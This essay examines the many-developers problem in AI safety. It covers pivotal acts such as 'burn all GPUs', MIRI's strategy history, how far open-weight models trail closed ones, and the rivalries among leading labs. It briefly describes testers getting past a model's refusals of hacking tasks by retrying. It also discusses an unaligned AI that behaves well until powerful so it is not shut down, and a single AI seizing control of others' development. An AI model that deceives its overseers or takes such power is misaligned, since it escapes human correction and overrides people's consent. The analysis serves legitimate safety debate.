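# If others will build dangerous AI anyway: pivotal acts, defensive acceleration and the charge that both feed the race

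## Why switching off one AI does not remove the danger from the others

In AI safety, the many-developers problem is that making one AI system safe, or switching it off, does not stop other developers from building an unsafe one. Companies, governments, universities and groups of volunteers all train AI models, and none of them controls what the rest do. Proposed solutions range from a worldwide halt to AI development to a single trustworthy AI that stops everyone else's. Some of these proposals may add to the danger, because a developer that plans to be first gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

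The feared AI is an unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and it is unaligned if it does not reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that the danger comes from indifference rather than hatred, because people need scarce resources to survive and a very capable AI could have other uses for them. They also warned that an unsafe AI might behave well until it became powerful, since its makers would otherwise destroy it. Good behavior in early tests would then be weak evidence of safety.

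### What an off switch can reach

Even if a company could always switch off its own dangerous AI, which is disputed for very capable systems, doing so would stop only that one system. The company's rivals would still have theirs, and the chips, the published research and the money to be made from AGI would all remain. The company itself could start again a year later under a new chief executive.

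Even a single AI may be impossible to switch off if it is an open-weight model. Its parameters (the numbers it learned in training, which together make up the model) are public, so anyone can download and run it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains that once a developer releases such a model, it can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its use or ban a user. People who run copies on their own machines can remove the safeguards, though sometimes they hardly need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a few of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a small number of times.

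The argument that most writers in this debate share runs as follows.

1. An unaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.
2. Several actors will be able to build an AGI.
3. The number of such actors grows with time, as computing power gets cheaper and methods become known.
4. Some of them will not take enough care to make their AGI aligned.
5. So one safe project is not enough. Somebody also has to deal with the risk from the others.

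The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, who published the essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* in 2022. In its fourth point, he argues that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI, because "GPUs are everywhere" (GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models) and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. Two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, he writes, "5 other actors will have the capability" to do the same, followed by "increasingly weak actors with a smaller and smaller fraction of total computing power". In his view, this puts a time limit on the problem, and the powerful actors would only postpone it if they all held back together. Removing it would require progress in both hardware and software to stop completely, everywhere on Earth.

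The essay's fifth point considers building an AI too weak to hurt anyone and stopping there. Yudkowsky compared such a system to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing to prevent a careless rival from destroying the world six months later. (His example of a rival was Facebook AI Research, which he chose because its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety.) Restraint by the leading developers therefore only delays the danger.

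Yudkowsky did not explain how he arrived at the two years or the five actors. The figures are best read as an illustration of how the danger grows. The argument would still hold with quite different numbers, but not if the ability to build AGI stayed with one or two developers for decades.

### Where people disagree

Sceptics of AI catastrophe reject the argument at its first step, and if they are right the rest of it doesn't matter. People who do think an unaligned AGI would be dangerous disagree about a narrower question, which is whether a single failure anywhere would be enough to cause a global disaster. The argument in its stark form assumes that it would. If the rest of the world, with its own aligned AIs, could contain one bad system, it would be enough for most developers to be careful. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) treated whether one failure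 is enough as a fact about the technology that nobody gets to choose, like the speed of light.

How easily the ability to build AGI spreads depends on whether the main constraint is insight or hardware. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, held up by missing insights rather than slow hardware. Insights spread when employees change jobs or papers are published, and a rival often learns a good deal just from seeing that something is possible. If AGI needs giant data centres, which don't spread this way, far fewer actors could build it, and they would be easier to monitor.

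The same 2010 paper cites earlier work by Shulman on the worry that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win an AI arms race. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky reasoned more hopefully that if a method for building safe AI exists and is not too hard, most researchers will copy it, since few of them want to build a dangerous machine. Laws could influence the rest by making developers report their safety plans or pay for the damage they cause. In this picture, carelessness shrinks as knowledge grows but never quite reaches zero, so the question of whether one failure is enough remains.

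If anyone can build AGI, several actors could, and this step of the argument is the hardest to dispute because so many companies already compete with similar models. The step to the conclusion deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It follows that one safe project is not enough, but not that it would achieve nothing. The project might share its methods, or its AI might help to detect and block dangerous AIs.

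### Ten projects

Suppose ten projects each build an AGI, and each project has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the total risk is about 40%.

If one of the ten projects becomes perfectly safe, the other nine still carry a 5% risk each, and the total risk is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A complete solution to the alignment problem that only one project uses therefore lowers the total by three percentage points. If the safe project also halves the risk from each of the other nine, the total falls to 1 − 0.975⁹, or 20%, so most of the improvement comes from its effect on the others.

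Making one project perfectly safe can also raise the total risk. Suppose the safe project's progress alarms its rivals, who cut their testing short to keep up, and the risk from each of them rises from 5% to 6%. The total risk is then 43%, which is higher than if no project had been made safe. If each rival's risk rises above about 5.5%, the increase outweighs the benefit of having one perfectly safe project.

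| Case | Risk from each other project | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No project is perfectly safe | 5% | 40% |
| One is perfectly safe, the others do not change | 5% | 37% |
| One is perfectly safe and halves the others' risk | 2.5% | 20% |
| One is perfectly safe and the others hurry | 6% | 43% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the projects fail independently. Real projects use similar data and methods and hire from the same pool of people, so they may well share a flaw. In the extreme case, where all ten fail together or none does, the total risk is only 5%. A private fix by one project then leaves the total at 5%, while a fix that everybody adopts removes the risk. So the more alike the projects are, the more it matters whether a safe developer publishes what it knows.

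The example also assumes that every project carries the same risk, which overstates how much the safe project reduces the total. If one reckless project has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and nine careful ones have a 2% chance each, the total risk is 42%. Making one of the careful projects perfectly safe lowers it to 40%, while making the reckless one perfectly safe lowers it to 17%. The teams that work hardest on alignment are presumably already among the careful ones, so the gain from their success could be smaller than three points if it stays with them.

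Finally, ten is an arbitrary number, and it will grow if the ability to build dangerous AI spreads, as the argument claims. With twenty projects at 5% each, the total risk is 64%. As long as new projects keep arriving and each carries some fixed risk, the total approaches 100%.

### How far the followers trail in late 2026

How quickly does the ability to build leading models spread? Open-weight models give one measure, since whatever they can do is available to everybody.

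On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 368. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days before that date. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. Several flagship open-weight models since 2024 had similar lags when they were released, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Ergo.

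Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. *Open-weight models*, a running list of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For hacking ability alone, the group estimated six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had estimated four to seven months for hacking in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On AISI's 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months before it. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole company networks. In one of these, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

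The smallest figures may be too small. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, and followers may do more of this than leaders. Raschka also cautions that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. The best AI that anyone can download is therefore probably more than three months behind the best AI in existence, but the gap would have to be much larger to match the two years in Yudkowsky's essay.

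Still, a developer that can run a copy of last spring's best model can't necessarily train next year's. Training requires computing power, which is far more concentrated than the phrase "GPUs are everywhere" suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google has about a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and the computing power they rent abroad.

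Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts computing power by location and shows a similar imbalance. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, although the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The gap between the largest sites is even wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's biggest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

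So a country with perhaps a tenth of the computing power produces models that trail the leaders by a few months. This weakens the hope that a shortage of chips will keep the number of capable developers small. One possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI has raised it as a way for Chinese and open-weight developers to keep up. If followers rely heavily on distillation, a pause by the leaders would slow everyone, because the followers' progress depends on the leaders', but it would mainly let followers catch up if they rely mostly on their own research. The lag figures alone are not enough to determine which is the case.

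On balance, the evidence as of late 2026 supports the claim that AI abilities spread quickly once someone has demonstrated them. It gives less support to the claim that ever weaker actors will be able to build the most advanced systems themselves, because only a few developers can train a leading model so far, and they depend on a handful of chip owners. The evidence also doesn't show that AGI would spread as today's models do, since a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead of its competitors.

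### Who has to cooperate

Yudkowsky sorted the possible responses by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent, will and money for a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most people, or most governments, to cooperate, but still works if a few refuse. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone refuses.

He preferred local strategies where they were available. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he observed, but much easier than achieving worldwide political change, which takes decades and a lot of luck. He also thought that majoritarian strategies work only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. If one can, sooner or later one will. Developers who agree to cap their own AIs at a safe level do not change this unless the capped AIs can stop the uncapped ones. The sponge example from 2022 grew out of this idea.

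In 2008 he thought there was a way round this difficulty, because he expected AI to improve in sharp jumps, with the first system past some threshold of intelligence largely determining what happened next. In that case the task would be local after all, and one group would only have to get alignment right once. But they would have to do it at the first attempt, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. If improvement turned out to be gradual, he thought it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs safe. The short lags of 2026 look more like the gradual case, at least so far, and in that case a safe first system does not automatically determine what later ones do.

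The four main answers to the problem require very different amounts of cooperation. One is for the first developer with an aligned AGI to use it to prevent anyone from building an unaligned one, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. In principle, a single group could do this without anyone else's agreement. Another is for a careful developer to stay ahead of the others through the most dangerous years. One company or country can attempt this too, though it works only while the rivals remain behind.

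The third answer is to defend against them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that protect people, which he calls defensive acceleration or d/acc. Many groups can work on such defences separately, but the defences have to hold against the most careless developer in the world. The last answer is to agree with the others that nobody will build the dangerous systems, which needs the most cooperation. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues expected a restrictive global treaty to be difficult to enforce, because AI promises such large benefits and advantages over competitors.

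## The case that the first aligned AI must stop further dangerous development

The first developer to build an aligned AGI has an advantage only until others catch up. Advocates of a pivotal act argue that the developer must use this time to stop anyone from building an unaligned AGI, because it may not get another chance. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started with a much more ambitious idea and arrived at this view over about fifteen years.

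### From the whole future to a single task

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI to arrive as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into this and decided he had been completely wrong. Around 2003, the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem, now better known as alignment.

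His proposed solution was an AI that would look after humanity's entire future by working out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, then acting on the answer. People at MIRI came to call this a sovereign, because it would act on its own judgement rather than wait for instructions. A sovereign would also have dealt with the problem of many developers building AI, since a friendly AI far more capable than any other could stop the dangerous ones.

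In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, discussed their strategy with three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript. Yudkowsky told them that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and that he didn't expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it". He did not insist that MIRI build the AI itself. But he had little hope of taking a set of safety results to an unrelated AGI project thirty years later, because he thought the builders would have to work with safety in mind from the start. He expected about 10% of the work to go into giving the AI the right goals, and the other 90% into designing the rest of the system so that those goals still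 worked as the AI improved itself.

Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for a small, hand-picked team, and wanted MIRI to turn it into an academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would like that better if he could see how everyone could know how to build a Friendly AI without someone knowing how to build an AGI five years earlier. Muehlhauser also feared that somebody would use published work on Friendly AI to build an unsafe one. Karnofsky answered that people had previously agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with a government taking control.

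This exchange already contains much of the later debate. A small, secretive team looks attractive if open research helps careless developers as much as careful ones, but unnecessary and rather alarming if governments will step in once they recognise the danger.

The other developers also influenced what kind of AI Yudkowsky thought worth building. When the sceptics asked about an AI that only answers questions and has no goals of its own, he said it might be possible but would take 50 years longer than a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser said researchers could choose the slowest and safest approach if they could convince the whole world to stop building AI.

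An early version of the limited plan came up in the same conversation. Yudkowsky imagined a stage at which researchers basically know what they want from a Friendly AI but don't trust themselves to get it right on the first attempt, so they build a weaker design that people supervise. He said they should use such a system "to get out of that state", which was itself dangerous, and not let it "optimize the galaxy".

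MIRI later adopted something close to this as its main idea. One participant in an online discussion of Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) tentatively dated the switch to around 2016. The new aim was a limited AI that could do enough science and engineering to stabilise the world. A team of researchers, probably uploads (people whose scanned brains run as software), would then solve the original problem without having to hurry.

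People close to MIRI disagree about how central the first plan was. Dai, who had argued against it since 2004, first called it a plan "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world", then changed the wording to "world-altering" after objections. One objector, Oliver Habryka, runs the internet forum LessWrong and had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He remembered a different plan, which was to make technical progress on alignment, build up a research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. He saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever is going to build extremely powerful AI anyway to use it to prevent a catastrophe.

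Others in the discussion quoted a video, online since 2011, in which Yudkowsky says of building a Friendly AI, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." They also found a 2013 MIRI text according to which Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or at least "a functional equivalent", creating one. This is good evidence of what Yudkowsky intended up to about 2013. It is weaker evidence about his colleagues, who may well have had other intentions, and it doesn't settle what MIRI meant to do with the limited system that came later.

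### What makes an act pivotal

The term "pivotal act" for the decisive task comes from Arbital, a reference website where Yudkowsky explained many of his ideas. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference over the same period. Preventing anyone from building an unaligned AGI is the standard example of a pivotal act, but the definition covers any action with so large a positive effect.

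Yudkowsky defined "pivotal act" in 2015. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post complaining about misuse of the term, it became popular only after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and most people then learned it from context. At first "pivotal" covered disasters as well as successes, which left researchers without a clear word for the successful actions alone. By late 2021 they used it only for good events that settle the outcome or drastically improve the odds.

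Arbital calls this a guarded definition, meaning that people should resist stretching it. Stretching it is tempting because almost anything can have some effect on the distant future. Suppose a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", but a researcher would rather write about driverless lorries and unemployment because they know they can finish that paper. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but unemployment among lorry drivers is only one of many influences on economic growth, so its effect on the chance of an arms race is tiny.

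By contrast, an AI that can build a human brain scanner would count as pivotal if its operators used the scanner to copy fifty researchers into software and run them 10,000 times faster than normal. Each would do about 27 years of thinking per day. This would not save the world by itself, because they might still fail to solve alignment. But nobody else would have anything like it, and the researchers could spend centuries on work they would otherwise have to rush to beat competitors.

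Arbital illustrates the idea with a deck of cards. A few of the cards are aces, which stand for superintelligent AIs, and the rest stand for ordinary AIs such as chess programs and voice assistants. A red ace stands for a good outcome and a black ace for a disaster. The dealer keeps turning over cards until an ace comes up.

If a shuffled deck contains R red aces and B black ones, the chance that the first ace is red is R/(R + B), however many other cards there are. Adding an ordinary card, or dealing 1% more slowly, affects when the first ace appears but not the chance that it is red. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable, but Arbital doesn't count it as pivotal. A joker that prevented any ace from coming up would also matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better, since it would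 rule out the red aces too.

Delay is more useful than this picture suggests, because people can use the extra time to learn how to build safe AI, which replaces black aces with red ones. The LessWrong post objects to calling something a pivotal act merely because it delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter on the post pointed out that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if the plan is sure to work within six years.

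Arbital also classifies a number of specific events.

| Event | Pivotal? |
|---|---|
| A limited AGI prevents all hostile superintelligences, at least temporarily | Yes |
| A limited AGI copies people into software and runs them at very high speed | Yes |
| Enhancement makes some people much more intelligent than anyone alive today | Yes |
| A world government closely monitors dangerous technologies | Borderline |
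| A widely used gene therapy gives everyone the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120 | Borderline |
| An expensive, unreliable treatment adds 5 IQ points | No |
| Somebody makes a billion dollars on the stock market | No |
| Somebody cures cancer | No |
| Somebody proves the Riemann hypothesis | No |

The last of these has since happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (November 2026), in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", reported that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". This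 left the many-developers problem unchanged, since Anthropic's rivals still had their chips and staff, and nobody had learned how to align an AGI. The proof did show how capable the leading AIs have become, and a system that can do this may be closer to being capable of a pivotal act. But that ability makes no difference to the problem until somebody uses it, and demonstrating it publicly might just as well encourage competitors.

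Another commenter on the LessWrong post thought it unhelpful to classify events as pivotal, because the term makes people look for heroic actions. The commenter argued that complex systems rarely become safe that way. A nuclear power station, for example, is safe because its designers intervene in many places and add several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to another. A defender of the term replied that this is only a general rule, and that humanity would die if it followed the rule in a situation that was an exception. The defender argued that AGI is new, and that a long series of small improvements may not lead to safety without some decisive event.

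The underlying disagreement is about whether small improvements add up. Suppose again that ten projects each carry an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 40%. Ten modest safety measures, each cutting every project's risk by a tenth, would reduce the risk per project to 1.7% and the total to 16%, even though none of the measures is pivotal. With a hundred projects, the same measures would leave a total risk of 83%. Such measures can therefore be enough if there are few attempts, or if each new attempt is a good deal safer than the last, but if attempts continue at a fixed risk, somebody eventually has to stop them.

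### Working backwards from a good future

MIRI (2017) gives the fullest account of how a pivotal act would fit into history, in a fundraising post. MIRI started from the outcome it wanted, asked how that would most likely come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do at the time. The resulting chain has eight steps, each of which depends on the one after it, and MIRI acknowledged that it leaves out many subtleties.

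1. *A good long-run future.* Humanity works out what the best possible future would be and brings it about. Nobody can yet say much about this with confidence, and anyone who rushed to put their own idea into practice would probably make terrible mistakes.
2. *A stable period.* People need time to improve their judgement and to solve the alignment problem fully, including for AIs that act on their own.
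3. *An end to the acute risk period.* This is the time during which some developer could cause a catastrophe with AGI and nothing reliably prevents it. While it lasts, people have to make decisions under pressure.
4. *A technology that reduces the risk.* MIRI thought that several plausible future technologies could end the acute risk period.
5. *AGI that carries out limited tasks.* The likeliest way to get such a technology in time is for an AGI to do a fairly small set of concrete jobs in science and engineering.
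6. *A minimal aligned AGI.* Its developers give it only the capabilities that these jobs require.
7. *An adequate project with a lead.* The project must be far enough ahead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety, and must understand in detail how its system works.
8. *A suitable kind of AI.* Leading researchers deliberately choose approaches to AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

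The pivotal act takes place between the sixth step and the third, when the AGI does the work that ends the acute risk period. The limited system's great advantage over a sovereign is that it only has to give people time to work out what a good future looks like.

In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected readers who had taken the list for MIRI's own business plan. The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things turned out well, and MIRI itself was working on the eighth step rather than trying to build an AGI. The list is therefore not a prediction of success, since each step can be the most likely route to the one before it while the whole sequence remains unlikely. MIRI also thought that other routes deserved some effort.

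The argument is probably weakest between its fourth and fifth steps. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period. If something else could end that period sooner, such as enforceable limits on AI development, nobody would need to use an AGI to do it. In its 2024 update, MIRI explained that it had long placed more hope in aligned AI because an international agreement would so obviously be difficult. The case for a pivotal act therefore rested partly on a political judgement, which MIRI later reversed when it called for a worldwide halt.

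The seventh step is also very demanding. A project would have to make alignment a high priority and have strong security, enough resources and a policy of not publishing its research. It would also need what MIRI called trustworthy command. Bensinger explained that this means everybody in charge understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and the non-technical managers won't object if the technical ones have to delete the code or abandon the project. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

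The necessary lead may be hard to get. MIRI expected that developers would need a delay of several years to align most kinds of AGI after building them. In late 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a leader who stopped for several years would lose its lead long before it finished. The eighth step in the chain matters so much because a project that has chosen an understandable design from the beginning might need only a short pause.

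### Minimal, but not minimally aligned

Readers also misunderstood the phrase "minimal aligned AGI". At least two people read it as "minimally aligned" and concluded that developers should do the bare minimum of alignment work and then switch the system on. MIRI meant an AGI that is as safe as its developers can make it and has no more abilities than the task requires, because each additional ability has to be aligned and could go wrong.

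Arbital's example of the brain-scanning AI shows how developers could leave out an ability. They restrict the AI from modelling human minds in any detail, but it can still design and build extremely small machines. An AI that understands people poorly would presumably find it harder to manipulate them, and its task doesn't require that skill.

Under this plan, developers shouldn't rely on limiting a system's intelligence to make it safe. A commenter asked Bensinger whether they could just keep a system below the level of intelligence at which a known flaw would appear. Bensinger answered that they would probably be in a really bad position if they had to rely heavily on this. He said the system should do no more than necessary, but should also fail safely if it turns out to be much more intelligent than intended. He preferred a design that doesn't search for harmful solutions to one that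 searches for them and fails because it lacks the hardware.

It is easy to make an AI that is safe but useless for a pivotal act, like Yudkowsky's sponge. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Anybody who wants a limited AI has the difficult task of finding a pivotal act that requires so few dangerous abilities that an AI built only for that act would be much safer than a general one.

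MIRI's engineering-heavy research programme of 2017 was a new attempt at alignment, but in December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that it had "largely failed". In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. So he had already lost most of his hope that anyone would manage a pivotal act when he made the best-known argument for one.

### Burning all the GPUs

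In the sixth point of his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that while only one developer or a few have AGI, they must use it to do something drastic enough to prevent everybody else from building an unaligned one. Somebody therefore has to align a system that can carry out at least one very large task, so aligning a weak system is not enough.

His usual example of such a task is "burn all GPUs", though he doesn't advocate it. Tiny machines would have to hunt down the chips all over the world, in surroundings far too complicated for anyone to predict, and he thought this would make the AI needlessly difficult to align. He chose the example because every pivotal act he knew of was politically unacceptable, and he expected this to remain so. If someone is outraged by the idea of burning GPUs, he can truthfully reply that it is only "a mild overestimate" of the power that would be needed.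 (If it were not an overestimate, he added, burning the GPUs would be the smallest act that works, and he could no longer deny that he was proposing it.)

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test research proposals. If someone proposed to keep an AI safe by having people approve every step it takes, he would ask whether the method works for an AI that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. An AI may be too slow or too weak for that task if people can follow and check its every step, but if they can't, their approval doesn't make it safe. In his experience, many clever-sounding proposals fail in one of these two ways. He also denied that there is any weak pivotal act, meaning one that an AI could perform while being too weak to be dangerous.

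He set a low bar for calling an AGI "aligned" and would accept one that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought almost all the difficulty lay in getting from near-certain extinction to any decent chance that some people would survive.

It is hard to tell whether burning all the GPUs is a mild overestimate, because Yudkowsky didn't say which acts he thought would be sufficient. In the comments under the 2025 post about MIRI's early plan, Dai argued that it wouldn't work, since everyone would start building new GPUs the next day. If he is right, it is an underestimate, and either the AI would also have to prevent people from replacing the chips or somebody would have to make very good use of the time before they did. But a handful of companies own most of the world's AI computing power. If a few owners and governments could be persuaded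 to shut most of it down, stopping the others might take much less than an army of tiny machines.

### Should a few people decide for everyone?

An obvious objection is that a small group would gain enormous control over everybody's future. Soares agreed with a good part of this objection when he answered it in 2022. He wrote that it would be much better if a competent worldwide collaboration were managing the arrival of AGI, but that since there isn't one, the job falls to whoever is in a position to prevent the catastrophe. He also doubted that a large committee would do the job well, judging by how such institutions perform today.

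His main reply was that stopping the catastrophe and choosing the future are separate decisions, and that the small group should make only the first. He thought it should end the acute risk period and then leave the larger questions to some process in which people's moral views can continue to develop. He argued that nobody should make today's values, including his own, permanent. It would have been a tragedy if the ancient Romans had fixed their morality for all time, and later generations may well think the same of ours.

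Soares gave several reasons to expect the group to give up control. Once nobody could destroy the world with AGI, there would be no hurry, and people could study the options for as long as they liked. Anyone capable of solving alignment would have to be unusually competent and sane, and so more likely to see the danger of imposing their own views. The serious alignment researchers he knew were already trying to avoid doing that.

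This is a good answer to the fear that a few programmers would impose their own idea of utopia, but it barely addresses consent. Stopping all other AGI projects, perhaps by force, is already a huge decision to make for people who never agreed to it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects even to planning it, because the planning gives other developers reason to feel threatened. Soares's reasons for trust also depend on who builds the first aligned AGI. He was describing the alignment researchers of 2022, but it might belong to an army or a company with shareholders.

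Building a limited AGI instead of a sovereign demands less of the AI but requires more trust in the people who control it. A sovereign, once switched on, would pursue its goals whatever its makers wanted later, while a limited AGI would keep taking orders. In an Arbital article that a commenter quoted under Dai's post, Yudkowsky conceded that a limited AGI "may tempt the users in ways that a Sovereign would not". Those users would have to give up the most powerful tool in the world after using it once.

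Dai doubted that a small team could have earned this trust. Most of the world would have refused if anyone had asked, and a team that works fast and in secret has no obvious way to ensure that what it builds is governed legitimately. It can't easily check its own work either. Cryptographers have found wrong assumptions in security proofs years after publishing them for the whole research community to examine, and Dai thought alignment was much harder and had far fewer people to look for mistakes.

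Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, took the other side, partly as devil's advocate. As Byrnes understood it, the argument for the plan had always been that it was very bad but every other plan was even worse, so a critic had to name a better plan as well as list this one's faults. Dai's alternative was to slow AI down and meanwhile raise a generation of much more intelligent people, for instance by selecting embryos. Byrnes was not convinced, because he thought the geniuses alive today had done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe.

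## The case for being first and keeping the lead

The companies that now lead AI development grew partly out of the same worry. Their founders expected somebody to build AGI whatever they did, and several thought it could end very badly. But they drew a milder conclusion than Yudkowsky, that careful people should build it first, or at least stay among the leaders, and use that position to improve the outcome. Writers on strategy have since applied the same reasoning to countries.

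### What the founders feared from each other

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, when they had hardly any rivals. The following year, Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was "my number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military uses, which suggests they worried about what a powerful owner might do with their work.

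Some outsiders saw DeepMind under Google as the danger. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory with the mission "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", as quoted by the website Tech Emails.

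Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman's warning that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's first employees "massive counteroffers" in order to kill the project.

OpenAI's founders soon distrusted each other too. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship." Sutskever shared the concern, and concluded that OpenAI shouldn't adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator either. Musk left the board in 2018 and wrote that December that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis".

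In its charter, also from 2018, OpenAI tried to limit the rivalry. It promised to stop competing with any careful project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI would decide for itself which projects qualified.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that they faced a dilemma, because not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wrote this years later as head of a leading company, so it is better evidence of how Anthropic justifies itself now than of what its founders thought in 2021. Within about a decade, the wish to put AGI in safer hands had led to two more developers.

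### Leading by example

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic's plan is to rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, and calls the plan a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that competitors can copy them, and competitors have a reason to copy them because good practices help Anthropic attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few employees have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

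There is some evidence that a leading AI company's safety practices can influence its competitors. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. However, the British government was also asking AI companies for safety policies that autumn, before its international summit on AI safety, so Anthropic's example may not be the only reason they did so.

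The argument can hold even if a careful company has only a small influence on its competitors. Suppose that nine projects each carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and a tenth, run by the careful company, carries 2%. If the risks are independent, the total is about 38%. Without the careful company it would be 37%, so the company makes things slightly worse if it doesn't affect the others. But if the other nine would each have carried a 5.3% risk without its example, the total without it would have been 39%, so the company makes the world slightly safer. If its competition instead makes the others hurry, a similarly small change in their risk would add to the total.

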